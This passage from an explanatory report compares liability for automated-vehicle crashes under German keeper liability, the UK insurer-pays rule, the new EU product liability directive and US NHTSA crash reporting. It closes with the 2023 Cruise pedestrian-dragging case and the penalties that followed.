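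Strict liability does not normally apply to vehicles that can't go faster than 20 km/h, but the Act removes this exception for driverless vehicles. Otherwise, the keeper of a slow shuttle in a pedestrian zone would not be strictly liable. A robotaxi company also can't use the terms of its app to exclude or limit its liability for injuries to paying passengers.

Victims can lose their rights under the Act if they don't report the accident to the keeper within two months of learning about the damage and who is liable for it. Missing the deadline doesn't affect their rights if the keeper has heard about the accident in another way or the delay was not their fault, for instance because of a long stay in intensive care.

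### The driver's presumed fault and the victim's share

Under section 18, the driver is also liable unless they can prove they were not at fault. Someone using driver assistance would have to show that they had supervised it carefully.

For a level 3 driver, a log without a takeover request could be enough, unless the system obviously could no longer handle the driving. After a request, the driver must take over "without delay". According to a paper from the Deutscher Bundestag, the German parliament, this means without culpable hesitation, which has to be judged case by case. The driver in the motorway example, who ignored a request for more than 13 seconds, would probably fail this test.

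The victim would have to prove that the technical supervisor of a driverless vehicle had carelessly neglected a duty, because the law does not presume fault. This burden of proof rarely affects what the victim receives, because the keeper is liable anyway.

Section 9 reduces the compensation if the victim was also at fault. The court weighs the victim's behaviour against the danger from the vehicle and any fault by its driver. If the victim was grossly careless, the award can fall to zero despite the keeper's strict liability. But under the German Civil Code, children under ten are generally not responsible for carelessness in a collision with a car. An eight-year-old who cycles out from between two parked cars would normally receive full compensation.

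Keeper liability protects the person in the driver's seat less well, because it does not cover people who were helping to operate the vehicle when they were injured. The user of a level 3 system is legally the driver, so they probably can't claim from the keeper if the system steers the car into a wall. They would need their own accident cover or a claim against the manufacturer.

### How much the keeper has to pay

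Section 12 caps liability under the Act. The caps are twice as high if automated driving caused the damage:

| Maximum per accident | Human driving, including driver assistance | Automated driving, from level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths and injuries | €5 million | €10 million |
| Property damage | €1 million | €2 million |

All the victims of an accident share these amounts. If a robotaxi injures two people whose claims are worth €9 million and €3 million, the total of €12 million exceeds the €10 million cap. Each victim receives five sixths of their claim, or €7.5 million and €2.5 million.

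For paid passenger transport, the injury cap rises by €600,000 for each injured passenger after the eighth. A driverless bus company with 12 injured passengers would therefore be liable for up to €12.4 million.

The caps don't apply to claims under the Civil Code, for which the victim has to prove fault. Someone who needs care for life may therefore still want to show that a robotaxi company neglected maintenance. The cyclist in the common example doesn't need to prove fault, because 800,000 euros is far below either cap.

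### Why Germany kept this system

Germany allowed level 3 driving in 2017 and driverless vehicles in approved areas in 2021. The legislature kept the existing liability structure rather than making the manufacturer primarily liable, and raised the liability caps to reflect the greater risk.

Germany kept keeper liability for self-driving cars mainly to protect victims. This liability doesn't depend on a human mistake, so it still applies when there is no driver. Every car also needs liability insurance, and German law lets victims claim directly from the insurer. As the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages point out, victims can get compensation without first resolving technical questions or a long dispute about fault.

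When a private owner is liable for a computer's mistakes, the owner's insurer pays and can then claim from the manufacturer, so the rule may be less unfair than it seems. The keeper of a driverless vehicle will usually be a company anyway. The 2021 bill, published by the Deutscher Bundestag, assumed that private citizens would not be keepers of such vehicles for the foreseeable future.

The research service concludes that keeping this liability fully protects accident victims. This slightly overstates the protection, given the caps and the weak position of an injured level 3 driver. The system has also had little testing with automated vehicles. Mercedes-Benz and BMW had approval for level 3 systems, but announced in early 2026 that they would drop them because of high costs and low demand.

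### Britain's rule that the insurer pays

In Britain, the victim of an ordinary road accident has to prove that a driver was careless. That rule would not work for a car whose user was allowed to look away. The *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* therefore makes the insurer directly liable if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The Act has applied in England, Wales and Scotland since April 2021. The legal scholar James Goudkamp considers it by far the most important British development on civil liability for automated vehicles.

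The insurer is liable even if the vehicle only partly caused the accident. Unlike Germany, Britain doesn't cap compensation for injuries, but it does cap compensation for property damage, currently at £1.2 million. The insurer doesn't have to pay for damage to the automated vehicle itself.

Clyde & Co's *Automated Vehicles on UK Roads* (2025) calls the British insurer's liability "quasi-strict". The victim must show that the vehicle caused the accident, but doesn't need to prove a defect. Suppose a cyclist falls in front of a robotaxi that is driving perfectly and has no time to stop. In Germany the accident clearly involves the operation of the vehicle, so the keeper is liable, subject to any reduction for the cyclist's fault. A British insurer could argue that the cyclist's fall was the only cause.

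The Act applies the usual rules on contributory negligence, the British term for the victim's share of the blame. A court can't compare a cyclist's carelessness with a machine's, so the Act treats the vehicle's behaviour as if it were the insurer's fault.

The Act also covers the person in the driver's seat, whom ordinary British motor insurance usually doesn't cover if they caused the crash. If the system steers into a wall, the injured user can claim from the car's insurer. But the user gets nothing if the accident was entirely due to their carelessness in letting the car start driving itself when it wasn't appropriate.

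### Altered and outdated software

An insurer can refuse to compensate an insured person for injuries that result directly from either of the following:

- software changes that the policy prohibits, if the insured person made them or knew about them
- a missing safety-critical update, if the insured person knew or should have known that it was safety-critical.

For an insured person who didn't take out the policy, such as the owner's partner, a prohibited change counts only if that person knew the policy prohibited it.

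These exclusions don't affect a cyclist, because the insurer has to pay the cyclist in full and can then recover the money from the insured person responsible, as far as the policy allows. An owner who ignores an important update could owe the insurer £800,000 in the common example. That seems very harsh for someone who dismissed a notification, and few private owners could pay it. It would be safer if the car could not drive itself until it had installed the update.

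### Which vehicles the British rule covers

The Act covers only vehicles that the Secretary of State for Transport has put on an official list, which is published on the government page *Self-driving vehicles listed for use in Great Britain*. A car can qualify only if it can safely drive itself, in at least some situations, without a person monitoring it. Driver assistance doesn't qualify, so someone injured by a car using it has to bring an ordinary claim against the driver or a product liability claim.

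The first important use of the list is for robotaxi pilots. The government's guidance *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme*, published on 31 March 2026, covers services without a safety driver. To take part, a vehicle must be listed under the 2018 Act, according to Mondaq's *Self driving vehicles take to the road*. People injured by such a robotaxi can therefore use the insurer-pays rule even though the newer law is not fully in force. In trials where a safety driver has to monitor the car, it isn't "driving itself" under the Act, so the victim needs an ordinary negligence claim.

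The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* will replace the list with formal authorisation, which also gives the user-in-charge immunity from prosecution. It will change the insurance test from whether the vehicle is insured at the time of the accident to whether an insured person is using it. For an empty robotaxi, that "person" will presumably be the company that operates it, though the wording clearly suits a car with someone inside better.

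These changes do not appear to have taken effect yet. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*, from August 2026, still treats listing and authorisation as alternatives. From 7 January 2027, companies may describe a vehicle as "self-driving" or "driverless" in marketing to end users only if it is listed or authorised. This restriction should help buyers recognise which cars the insurer-pays rule covers.

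### Fleet policies and uninsured vehicles

The British government set out its thinking on insurance in the December 2025 call for evidence by Lightwood. For a car with a user-in-charge, the registered keeper will have to arrange a policy that covers both the human driver and the automated system. For a robotaxi fleet, the licensed operator will probably be responsible for insurance. The government expects operators to buy policies that cover many vehicles, and these policies may also need to cover mistakes by remote staff. It asked whether this requires new kinds of insurance, and whether a company's cover should count when regulators assess its finances.

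A private owner of a driverless car may remain responsible for insuring it, even if a licensed operator oversees its journeys. This creates a risk that the policy will lapse while the car keeps driving.

In Britain, the insurer-funded Motor Insurers' Bureau normally pays when an uninsured human driver injures someone. For uninsured automated vehicles, the government says only that it is working with the Bureau to give victims a route to compensation. The difficulty is probably that the Bureau's ordinary scheme depends on a driver's liability, and the user of an automated vehicle may have done nothing wrong. Under the 2018 Act, the owner is liable in place of an insurer only if the vehicle is legally exempt from compulsory insurance, as some public bodies' vehicles are.

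The government should close this gap before it authorises private driverless cars. Until it does, someone hit by an uninsured one might have only a product liability claim to rely on, which the 2018 Act was meant to spare them. Detailed proposals may come with the draft regulations. Clyde & Co's *Automated vehicles* (2025) expected the government to consult on those in the second half of 2026.

### The common example in Germany and Britain

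The cyclist has lost 1,000,000 and is 20% to blame. In version A, a robotaxi is 80% to blame. In version B, the car has driver assistance, and the driver is 60% to blame and the manufacturer 20%. The table assumes that the British robotaxi is listed and that everyone except the manufacturer has valid motor insurance.

| | Germany | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Version A: who pays the cyclist | the keeper's insurer, €800,000 | the vehicle's insurer, £800,000 |
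| Version A: what the insurer can recover | up to €800,000 from the developer of the system or the supplier of a faulty part | up to £800,000 from the same companies |
| Version B: who pays the cyclist | the insurer of the keeper and driver, €800,000 | the driver's insurer, £800,000 |
| Version B: what the insurer can recover | €200,000 from the manufacturer | £200,000 from the manufacturer |

The cyclist receives 800,000 in all four cases. In version B, this is because Germany and Britain both let a victim collect the whole amount from one of several people who caused the same injury. The insurer bears the risk that the manufacturer can't pay in those countries, while in Florida the cyclist does. The insurer also normally can't recover the driver's 600,000, because the policy exists to protect the driver.

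The two countries differ if the driver in version B did nothing wrong. Suppose the assistance system swerves too suddenly for anyone to correct it, and the manufacturer is 80% to blame. In Germany the keeper's insurer still owes €800,000. In Britain the motor insurer owes nothing, because the driver wasn't careless and the 2018 Act doesn't cover driver assistance. The cyclist would have to prove a defect to get £800,000 from the manufacturer. Driver assistance is far more common than automated driving, so this gap probably affects more people than any problem with robotaxis.

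In version A, the insurer may have nobody to sue. If the company that keeps the robotaxi also developed its driving system, a claim against the developer would be against the insurer's own customer. The company would instead pay for its mistakes through higher premiums.

### Whether victims are paid faster and with less argument about blame

Official explanations of both systems emphasise speed. The explanatory notes to the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* describe the aim of compulsory motor insurance as compensating victims "quickly and fairly". These systems are plausibly faster than a product liability lawsuit like *Benavides v. Tesla*, because a German or British cyclist can claim from a robotaxi's insurer without proving a defect.

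There seem to be no published figures on how long claims involving automated vehicles take in Germany or Britain. The time also depends on the injury, since a serious brain injury can take years to assess, whoever is liable.

In Britain, establishing whether the system was on could cause delays. *Clearing the road ahead*, by the law firm DWF, warns that liability will be hard to settle without time-stamped data on this. The warning applies less to the cyclist than to others. If one insurer covers both the driver and the system, it owes the cyclist compensation if either the driver was careless or the system caused the crash, so it could pay before reading the logs.

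If the self-driving system was on, the car's insurer compensates the person in the driver's seat for their injuries. If it was off and that person caused the crash, they normally get nothing for their injuries, pay the policy excess and may lose their no-claims discount. Some drivers will therefore be tempted to say that the car was driving itself.

The systems remove only some arguments about blame. The insurer can still argue that the cyclist had no lights, and each percentage point of the cyclist's fault reduces the award by 10,000. Weightmans, another law firm, expects new disputes about whether the vehicle was operating beyond its approved limits, whether it gave warnings and which company was responsible. Most of these should be between insurers and companies, so the victim need not wait for them to be settled.

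### Whether manufacturers escape

Critics often object that an insurer may pay the victim and never pursue the manufacturer. Car owners would then pay for defective software through their premiums, and the manufacturer would have less reason to fix it. Victims in both countries can still sue the manufacturer, but they have little reason to once they are fully compensated, so internal evidence like that revealed in *Benavides* might never reach a courtroom.

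The British rules on recovery show why this could happen. Under the 2018 Act, anyone else who is liable to the victim is equally liable to the insurer. The insurer therefore has to prove what the victim would have had to prove, including a defect if it sues under product liability law. It can sue only after its own liability to the victim is settled, and then has two years to do so. If it recovers more than it paid, it must give the victim the difference.

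Whether to sue is a business decision. Suppose proving a software defect costs an insurer £150,000 that it can't get back, and it has a 50% chance of winning:

| Claim against the manufacturer | Amount at stake | Expected recovery | Expected result after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version B crash | £200,000 | £100,000 | loss of £50,000 |
| One version A crash | £800,000 | £400,000 | gain of £250,000 |
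| Ten version B crashes with the same defect | £2,000,000 | £1,000,000 | gain of £850,000 |

The insurer would drop a single version B claim even though the manufacturer was partly to blame. The last row shows the advantage an insurer has over an individual victim, since the insurer may see the same fault in many crashes and can spread the cost of one expert report across them.

There is little evidence on what happens in practice. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages state that German insurers' recovery claims are often slow and often fail because insurers can't prove a specific breach of duty, partly for lack of access to system data. Their paper relies on a law journal article for this and gives no figures. It also reports that hardly any level 3 or driverless vehicles are in use, so the statement can't be based on many cases involving them. No British court appears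 to have decided a recovery claim under the 2018 Act.

The same paper predicts that manufacturers will bear more of the cost over time. That could still happen if insurers get better data and defects become easier to prove under the EU's new product liability law.

The available loss data show how often victims claim, not how much insurers recover. In 2024, the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles in the United States with those for human drivers. They found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims for the driverless cars. Waymo took part in the study, and the results don't show how other companies' systems would perform. But insurers could use similar comparisons to charge more for a model with poor software, which would put pressure on its manufacturer without a lawsuit.

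The objection is therefore strongest for privately owned cars, where the owner pays the premium and the manufacturer may notice little. It is weaker for robotaxis, because the company that pays for the insurance often controls the software or can choose another supplier. Making victims wait while companies argue would be a poor way to put pressure on manufacturers. Governments could instead require insurers to report suspected software defects to the safety regulator, even when a claim is too small to pursue, and to publish how much they recover from manufacturers each year.

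## Claiming against the manufacturer under European Union product liability law

A new EU law should make it easier for an insurer that has paid an injured cyclist to recover the money from the manufacturer. As before, manufacturers must pay for harm from a defective product even if they were careful. But courts can now order them to hand over evidence, and in some situations must presume that the product was defective. Both injured people and insurers that have taken over their claims can use the new rules.

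### Which cars and countries the new law covers

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The 1985 directive still covers older products, so it will continue to apply to most cars on the road for years.

Which rules apply depends on when the manufacturer first supplied the individual car, not when the model came out. A car that reached a dealer in November 2026 stays under the old rules even if a customer buys it in January. If a company builds robotaxis for its own service and never sells them, the relevant date is when each car was first used commercially.

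Under the old rules, the victim had to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, and EU law gave them no right to the manufacturer's data. Lawyers also disagreed about whether software was a product. This mattered less for cars, because faulty built-in software makes the car itself defective. For road accidents, the new rules on evidence are therefore a bigger change than the new rules on software.

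Each member state must pass its own law to implement the directive, and that law may be stricter or more lenient only where the directive allows. Germany did so by the deadline. Its cabinet adopted a draft in December 2025 (McDermott Will & Schulte, *Key changes in the revised German Product Liability Act*, 2026). The Bundestag passed the law on 8 October 2026, and it was published in the official gazette on 27 October (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

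The German government's draft law, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), would replace the Product Liability Act of 1989 and follows the directive closely. It drops the German cap of €85 million for all injuries from the same defect, because the directive forbids such caps. Removing the cap could matter if one software error injured people across a whole fleet.

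Austria is late in implementing the directive. The Justice Ministry's draft reached parliament on 23 October and the consultation ended on 12 November, but by 4 December the government had not introduced a bill, according to Januschewsky. If a country misses the deadline, victims generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company. National courts must still read existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and the state may owe compensation for the delay, but these remedies are less useful than a clear right to the sensor log.

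### Software as a product and the possible defendants

The *Directive on liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2024) covers software whether it runs in the car or in the cloud. It also treats a digital service as part of the product if the product needs the service to perform one of its functions and the manufacturer controls or approves the service. One example it gives is the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system. Live map data for a robotaxi would probably qualify too. A mobile phone network does not count as part of the product, but a robotaxi that becomes dangerous when it loses its connection may itself be defective.

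The law is less clear about a remote assistant who approves a bad manoeuvre. The directive doesn't cover services as such, and a human decision is hard to describe as a digital service. The victim might need to bring an ordinary negligence claim against the assistant's employer.

A cyclist can choose among several defendants:

- the manufacturer of the vehicle
- the developer of a driving system that made the vehicle defective
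- a company that substantially modified the vehicle without the manufacturer's consent
- the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU, if the manufacturer is based elsewhere
- a dealer who can't name a responsible company in the EU, or their own supplier, within a month.

If a robotaxi company fits its own driving system to vans without the van maker's consent, it will probably count as the manufacturer of the whole modified vehicle. The company can escape liability by proving that the defect was in a part the modification didn't affect, such as the original brakes.

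Free, non-commercial open-source software is exempt, but a carmaker that builds it into a car is liable for its defects. A small software company can agree with a carmaker that the carmaker won't seek to recover compensation from it. This agreement doesn't affect the victim's claim.

The law covers injuries, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. It excludes property used only for work. A bicycle courier could therefore claim for a broken leg but not for a bicycle used only for deliveries.

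### What makes a driving system defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court looks at foreseeable use, how the company presents the product, safety rules and any ability of the product to learn after sale. Unlike a plaintiff relying on Florida's risk-utility test, the victim doesn't formally have to propose a better design, though a workable alternative would still be persuasive.

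Under the directive, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes mistakes people make because they aren't concentrating. Tesla's argument in *Benavides* that the driver ignored clear instructions would therefore carry less weight in the EU, at least if the company could foresee the inattention.

A court may also find a car defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. For software, the natural equivalent would be all cars running the same version. If courts accept that comparison, the first successful claim would save later victims much of the cost of an expert. A recall is relevant evidence but doesn't create a presumption of defect. A later update doesn't by itself prove that the earlier version was defective, because companies might otherwise hesitate to fix dangerous software.

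The law does not settle whether to compare a robotaxi with a careful human driver or with other automated driving systems. The choice could decide a claim by a cyclist who was hit while riding without lights at dusk.

### Obtaining the sensor log

The cyclist first has to make the claim plausible, for instance with a police report, a witness and photographs of the damage. The court must then order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. The court can also have the manufacturer compile new documents from its data and present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand. Lidar files that only the manufacturer's software can open might not be enough.

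Either side can request evidence from the other. A manufacturer that shows why it needs the evidence can ask for the cyclist's helmet-camera video or the receipt for a bicycle lamp.

Under the directive, the right to evidence applies only once a lawsuit has begun, so the letter asking the company to preserve its data is still necessary. The right also covers only evidence held by a party to the case. If the robotaxi's operator has the log and the cyclist sues only the software developer, the cyclist must rely on national rules to get the log. In Germany, the right to crash data through the keeper may help.

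To protect trade secrets, the court can limit who sees documents or attends hearings, or allow only redacted versions. The German chambers of commerce (DIHK) consider this insufficient without an "in-camera" procedure, in which the court examines secrets without showing them to the other side. Their concern is legitimate when the claimant's expert also works for a competitor. But if the claimant's side couldn't see the evidence at all, nobody could challenge the manufacturer's explanation of it. It seems better to have an independent expert, bound to secrecy, examine the evidence.

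The court must also consider the interests of third parties, including bystanders, and the GDPR continues to apply. In *Norra Stockholm Bygg* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU held that a court ordering disclosure must weigh the interests of the people whose data the documents contain, and consider measures such as pseudonymisation. For a crash, the order could cover the 30 seconds before impact and require the company to blur everyone except the cyclist and possible witnesses. An expert should still be able to check the original footage, because blurring might hide what the software had to recognise.

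### The presumptions

The victim still has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link. The directive helps with the defect and the causal link in five situations:

| What the victim establishes | What the court presumes | Example with a robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| the manufacturer did not disclose evidence as required | a defect | it refuses to hand over the sensor log |
| the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | a defect | its braking system does not meet the legal standard |
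| an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage | a defect | it suddenly drives onto the pavement |
| the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | the causal link | it can't recognise cyclists and hits one |
| proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | the defect, the causal link or both | nobody can explain why the neural network ignored the cyclist |

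The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions. To rely on the last one, the victim has to explain why proof is so difficult, but doesn't have to prove that difficulty or explain how the AI works. "Likely" is a much lower standard than the usual one in German courts, where the judge must be fully convinced. The directive doesn't define "likely" as a percentage, so courts in different countries may interpret it differently.

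### The invented crash when the manufacturer withholds the log

Suppose the robotaxi in version A first carried passengers in Munich in March 2027, and its manufacturer refuses to obey a court order to disclose the sensor log. The court must then presume that the robotaxi was defective. The cyclist doesn't have to show that the manufacturer meant to hide anything, as someone seeking the harshest American penalties for lost data would.

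This presumption doesn't cover causation. A collision with a cyclist is typical of a system that fails to recognise cyclists, so the court could presume the causal link as well. If nobody has identified the defect, though, it is harder to say what damage is typical of it. The cyclist's lawyer should therefore allege a specific fault, such as poor recognition at dusk, and ask for the evidence that would confirm or disprove it. The manufacturer could try to rebut the presumptions with test results, although the log it withheld would usually be the best evidence.

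The result is less certain if the log no longer exists. The manufacturer can't disclose data it doesn't have, and might argue that it hasn't broken the disclosure order. If the vehicle lacked a recorder that the law requires, the court must presume a defect. But if the vehicle had the recorder and somebody later deleted the data, the directive is unclear. The cyclist could still rely on the presumption for cases that are excessively difficult to prove, or on national rules about destroyed evidence.

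### Why another company's blame does not reduce the payment

The cyclist's own 20% share can reduce the award to €800,000, but a third party's share can't reduce it further. Suppose the robotaxi's 80% share of the blame consists of 50% for faulty software and 30% for an operator that left a sensor dirty:

| | What the manufacturer owes the cyclist | What it can try to recover from the operator |
|---|---|---|
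| EU product liability | €800,000 | €300,000 |
| Florida's rule, in euros | €500,000 | nothing |

The manufacturer therefore bears the risk that the operator can't pay. In version B, a manufacturer that was only 20% to blame could owe the cyclist the full €800,000 and would then have to seek €600,000 from the driver or the driver's insurer.

The same rule applies if a hacker causes the crash through a security flaw that made the car defective. This would help a German victim if the keeper could avoid liability because of the hacking.

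### Updates, learning and unknown dangers

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably didn't exist when it first supplied the product. For a car that receives updates, this defence largely disappears. As long as the manufacturer can supply updates, the car remains within its control, and it is liable for defects that arise from:

- software and updates, including changes through machine learning
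- a digital service that counts as part of the car
- a missing update that the car needs to remain safe
- a substantial modification.

The manufacturer is not liable merely because the owner failed to install an available safety update. An owner who is injured after ignoring an update may also receive less compensation. A cyclist hit by the car has no influence over updates, so the owner's neglect should not reduce the cyclist's claim if the car was defective.

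The manufacturer's main remaining defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible while the car was under the manufacturer's control. What its own engineers knew is irrelevant. Known problems such as low sun or wet roads would not qualify. A manufacturer might argue that an odd combination of shadows and clothing was undiscoverable, but according to the directive's introduction, a company that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm. Courts will have to decide how far that limits the defence.

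Member states can exclude this defence. They may keep existing exclusions if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. New exclusions must cover specific types of product, serve the public interest and be proportionate. The state must also normally wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion. Finland and Luxembourg excluded the defence entirely under the 1985 rules, while Germany's draft law keeps it, so a cyclist might win a claim in Finland that would fail in Germany.

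### The time limits

The victim has three years to sue from the day they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The claim also expires ten years after the individual product first came onto the market or into service, unless the victim has already sued. If a robotaxi entered service on 1 March 2027 and hit someone on 1 February 2037, the victim would have only four weeks to sue the manufacturer.

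The limit is 25 years if an injury was slow to appear and the victim could not sue in time. This longer limit mainly helps victims of harm such as disease caused by a chemical, since most crash injuries are obvious at once.

An ordinary update doesn't restart the ten-year limit on claims, but a substantial modification does. An update that turns driver assistance into automated driving could qualify, because it changes what the car does and creates new risks. Such an update might also bring a car from before December 2026 under the new law. But unless product safety rules set their own threshold, a change is substantial only if the manufacturer had not foreseen it in its original risk assessment. A company that sold the car with the promise of a later upgrade could argue that it had foreseen the change.

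The long period also gives companies a reason to keep test scenes and software versions for at least ten years.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, such as a claim that a robotaxi operator used its cars carelessly. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. If the victim proved the fault, courts could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the fault had caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

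Axel Voss, the German member leading the European Parliament's work on the proposal, called its withdrawal a strategic mistake, and consumer groups also regretted it. Kosma Złotowski, a Polish member responsible for another committee's opinion, had considered the proposal premature and unnecessary. Technology companies welcomed the withdrawal, arguing that the AI Act and the new product liability rules were enough.

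The withdrawal of the proposed AI Liability Directive makes little difference to a cyclist hit by a robotaxi in Germany, because claims against the keeper and the manufacturer don't depend on fault. It matters more for victims and harms that product liability law doesn't cover. If a robotaxi wrecks a plumbing firm's van, the firm can't claim under the new Product Liability Directive, which compensates only individuals. That directive also doesn't cover discrimination, such as when a robotaxi service's software systematically refuses rides in certain districts. Victims in these cases must rely on other national or EU rules, without the help the withdrawn proposal would have given them.

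### Whether the presumptions amount to automatic liability

Industry objects that a manufacturer may have to pay for an accident even though nobody has shown what was wrong with its product. In cases involving complex software, a court may presume both the defect and the causal link, and it is difficult to prove that a neural network was safe enough. The German industry federation BDI complains in *Regierungsentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts wird kritisch gesehen* (2026) that disclosure, easier proof for claimants and the end of liability caps upset a balanced system. The insurers' association GDV considers the shift against manufacturers excessive. Its members have mixed interests, since they insure manufacturers but will also use the new rules to recover money from them.

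Consumer groups reply that the old balance was mainly theoretical, because an injured person can't inspect the software. BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, wanted to reverse the burden of proof altogether, but lawmakers did not go that far. A cyclist who shows only that a robotaxi hit them has not shown that a defect is likely, and the manufacturer can still win by explaining the crash.

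Consumers have the better argument about withheld evidence, since a company can avoid that presumption by obeying the court's order to disclose it. Industry's case is stronger where a defect is difficult to prove. If judges treat every accident involving AI as excessively difficult and infer a likely defect from the crash alone, liability will be nearly automatic. Judges could prevent this by requiring some concrete sign of a defect, such as similar errors in other cars or a failure to react to a clearly visible cyclist.

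In *Product liability extended*, DIHK expects people to become more willing to sue, but the German government estimated that disclosure would cost companies only about €26,000 a year in total. That seems low, since a single expert report on driving software could cost more. The Commission must review the directive by 9 December 2030, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Few claims over cars sold under the new rules may have reached the highest courts by then.

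## Reporting crashes to regulators and losing permission to drive

A regulator can take a robotaxi fleet off the road within days, while a claim against a manufacturer can take years to resolve. US regulators learn about most crashes from the companies themselves.

### The federal crash-reporting order

NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automation since 2021. The current rules are in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025. It applies only to the manufacturers and operators that NHTSA has named (106 in May 2026), so private owners don't have to report anything.

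| What happened | Automated driving system | Driver assistance (level 2) |
|---|---|---|
| A death, or anyone taken to hospital | within five days | within five days |
| A vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | within five days | within five days |
| An airbag deployed | within five days | within five days |
| A vehicle needed towing | within five days | no report for this reason alone |
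| Only property damage | by the 15th of the next month, if the damage probably exceeds $1,000 or the automated car hit something | no report |

The deadline is counted from the day the company learns of the crash, even if its only source is a news article or a lawsuit. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

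The order applies if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a manufacturer can't avoid reporting a crash just because its system switched off at the last moment, as in the motorway example with the works van. The invented crash with the cyclist would have to be reported within five days in both versions.

NHTSA publishes the reports every month without personal information. Companies can also ask it to withhold three items as trade secrets: the version of the driving system, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. An injured cyclist would most want to read the last two, and may have to sue to get them.

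In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (May 2026), NHTSA decided to keep its crash-reporting order unchanged. It rejected proposals to add near misses, total mileage and independent checks of the reports, mostly because of the extra work. It also plans to make the order a permanent regulation.

### Why a crash report does not establish fault

In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board both opened investigations, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Under the order, hitting a pedestrian makes a crash reportable within five days, even if nobody is hurt. The form covers, among other things:

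- the vehicle identification number and whether the system was on
- what the car was doing before the crash
- the worst injury anyone has alleged
- the damage and any airbag deployment
- what data are available
- the company's written account.

Waymo said publicly that the child ran out from behind a tall SUV and that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child. Even if every entry on a crash report form is accurate, the form doesn't establish whether a careful driver would have been going slower than 17 mph outside a school, which is the question that would decide a claim.

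Companies must also report unproven allegations. A car can be "involved" in a crash without touching anything if somebody alleges that its braking or steering contributed. NHTSA doesn't wait for the facts to be verified because it wants to hear about crashes while the evidence is fresh. It describes the order as an early-warning mechanism for finding defects.

Crash report totals are a poor way to compare systems. NHTSA expects about 5,400 reports a year on crashes with automated driving systems and 3,700 on crashes with driver assistance. But only the first group includes crashes with minor damage, and the reports don't show how far each fleet drove. NHTSA also warns that companies sometimes confused the two types of system in earlier reports.

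### Cruise and the pedestrian in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in central San Francisco, then fled. The impact threw her in front of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car started to pull out of traffic, as programmed. It dragged the woman underneath it for about 20 feet, reaching roughly 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

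Cruise could blame the other driver for much of the first impact, but not for its own car dragging the pedestrian. Engineers Cruise hired to examine the crash concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and checked before driving on.

Many Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next day, when the company met officials from several agencies. Cruise planned to play the full video without explaining it. It had internet problems during some of these meetings, and its staff did not mention the dragging aloud. California's DMV said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted that it had shown the DMV everything. But its first written reports to NHTSA and its statements to journalists also left out the dragging, and the statements emphasised the human driver who had fled.

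The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. It did not find that employees had set out to deceive officials. But Cruise later admitted, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

| Authority | What it did |
|---|---|
| California DMV | suspended Cruise's permits for driverless service and driverless testing on 24 October 2023 |
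| California Public Utilities Commission | suspended Cruise's driverless passenger service; $112,500 penalty in 2024 |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million penalty in September 2024 and closer supervision |
| US Department of Justice | $500,000 criminal fine in November 2024, with prosecution deferred if Cruise kept to the agreement |

The three payments total about $2.1 million, and all were for what Cruise told or failed to tell the authorities rather than how the car drove. They were small compared with the woman's reported settlement of at least $8 million, and far smaller than the cost of losing the permits.

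Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide two days after the DMV's decision and recalled 950 cars to change how they respond to a collision. Its chief executive resigned in November 2023, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff in December. A year later, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business after putting more than $10 billion into it.

Incomplete disclosure was one of several causes. The DMV also found the cars unsafe, and General Motors cited growing competition and the cost of expanding. Cruise might still have been suspended if it had given a full account on 3 October, but it would then have had a software fault to fix, which is much easier than persuading a regulator to trust its reports again. A company in this position should put the worst fact in writing, send the complete recording and correct any earlier report that omitted that fact.

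### California's two regulators

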